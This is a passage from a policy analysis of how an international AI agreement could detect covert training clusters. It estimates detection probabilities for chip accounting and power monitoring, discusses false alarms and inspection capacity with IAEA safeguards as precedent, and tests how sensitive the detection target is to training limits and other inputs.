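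The figure falls further if the methods tend to fail against the same violators. Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful. The three methods have a 90%, 55% and 55% chance of catching a careless violator, and a 10%, 5% and 5% chance of catching a careful one. Each method's average chance is the same as before, but together they now catch only 58% of violators over six months, including 98% of the careless ones and 19% of the careful ones. Negotiators worry most about a government with its own intelligence service, which is more likely to be careful, so 19% is the more relevant figure for that case.

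A state that generated its own power would weaken two of the methods, because the site would not appear in a utility's records and no utility employee could report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that military reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, far more than the 2 megawatts this cluster needs.

The combined chance of detection is at least as high as that of the best single method, here chip accounting at 50%, which is a reason to invest in that method. If failures were independent, raising chip accounting to 80% would bring the combined chance over six months to 90%. Raising one of the weaker methods from 30% to 60% would bring it to only 86%.

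The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. Under a fixed training limit, a violator only has to stay undetected, so preventing a successful violation depends almost entirely on the probability of detection.

### Adding false alarms

Monitors can't look only at buildings large enough for 1,600 chips, because a violator could spread the chips over 16 sites of 0.1 MW each. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above that size. If monitoring wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have to investigate 100 to 300 compliant sites. If only one of the flagged sites is a real violation, an alarm has less than a 1% chance of being genuine. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, millions of commercial customers have loads of around 100 kW, so if monitors also screened ordinary businesses,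 a 1% rate would flag tens of thousands of them.

Combining methods raises the false-alarm rate too. Suppose each of the three methods independently flags 1% of compliant data centres. Inspectors could investigate whenever any method flags a data centre, or wait until two methods flag the same one.

| Inspectors investigate when | Chance of flagging the violator in six months | Compliant sites flagged |
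|---|---|---|
| Any method raises an alarm | 76% | 300–900 |
| At least two methods agree | 30% | 3–9 |

Neither rule meets the illustrative goal. The first flags about 3% of compliant sites and misses a quarter of violators, while the second misses most violators. Monitors would need better methods, because changing the rule for combining the existing ones only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

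False alarms also use up the time set aside for the response. If ten teams of inspectors each needed three days per site, they would take 30 days to clear 100 sites and 90 days to clear 300. The second figure exceeds the two months in the illustration, before any government has responded to a confirmed violation. Inspectors could wait for more evidence before raising an alarm, but that delays detection. The nuclear field never fully settled this trade-off. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes wide disagreement over how much timeliness inspectors need and whether to improve it or the sensitivity of detection.

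A violator could hide among the false alarms. Faulty sensors, clerical errors and unusual workloads would cause irregularities at honest sites every week. A cheating state that kept its own irregularities within the normal range would look like an honest one, and after several hundred harmless alarms, inspectors might stop taking them seriously. Alarms deter cheating only if they can lead to punishment, and governments are unlikely to impose sanctions over an alarm that is 99% likely to be a mistake.

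The best answer to this objection is to require inspectors to reach a finding on every alarm. In the 2001 IAEA glossary, which Cochran reproduces, the agency fully attains its inspection goal only if it has resolved, in a timely manner, every anomaly involving a significant quantity or more. An AI agreement could require the same for any discrepancy that might involve 1,600 chips. This would stop inspectors from dismissing alarms without resolving them, but they would need enough staff and a right of access to the sites.

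Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the IAEA lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at all facilities, hundreds of which pose very little risk. Cochran adds that resistance from member states also keeps inspections less frequent than the goals imply. The agency has responded partly by relaxing the goals for states it trusts more. According to teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), routine inspections of a common type of power reactor fall from four a year to one in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. An AI inspectorate could allow longer deadlines in countries whose chips it can account for, and concentrate its searches where the chip register shows a gap.

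### Which assumption matters most

Each input changes the target proportionally, so doubling the limit doubles the number of chips and doubling the time halves it, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at 10^25 FLOP, six months, 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Input | Values tried | Detection target (H100-equivalents) | Ratio between the targets |
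|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30% and 50% | 2,100 and 1,300 | 1.7 |
| Number format | 16-bit and 8-bit | 1,600 and 800 | 2 |
| Conversion time | 3 and 12 months | 3,200 and 800 | 4 |
| Training limit | 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP | 160 and 160,000 | 1,000 |

Engineers could narrow down the first two inputs with measurements, but this would make little difference to the kind of monitoring an agreement needs, because inspectors who can find 1,300 hidden chips can probably also find 2,100. The conversion time matters somewhat more, and governments can influence it by agreeing in advance how they will respond to a violation.

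The training limit matters far more than the other parts of a detection goal combined, because it determines the size of what must be detected. At a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the target is a 160 MW site that satellites would have a good chance of spotting during construction, whereas at 10^24 FLOP it is 20 servers.
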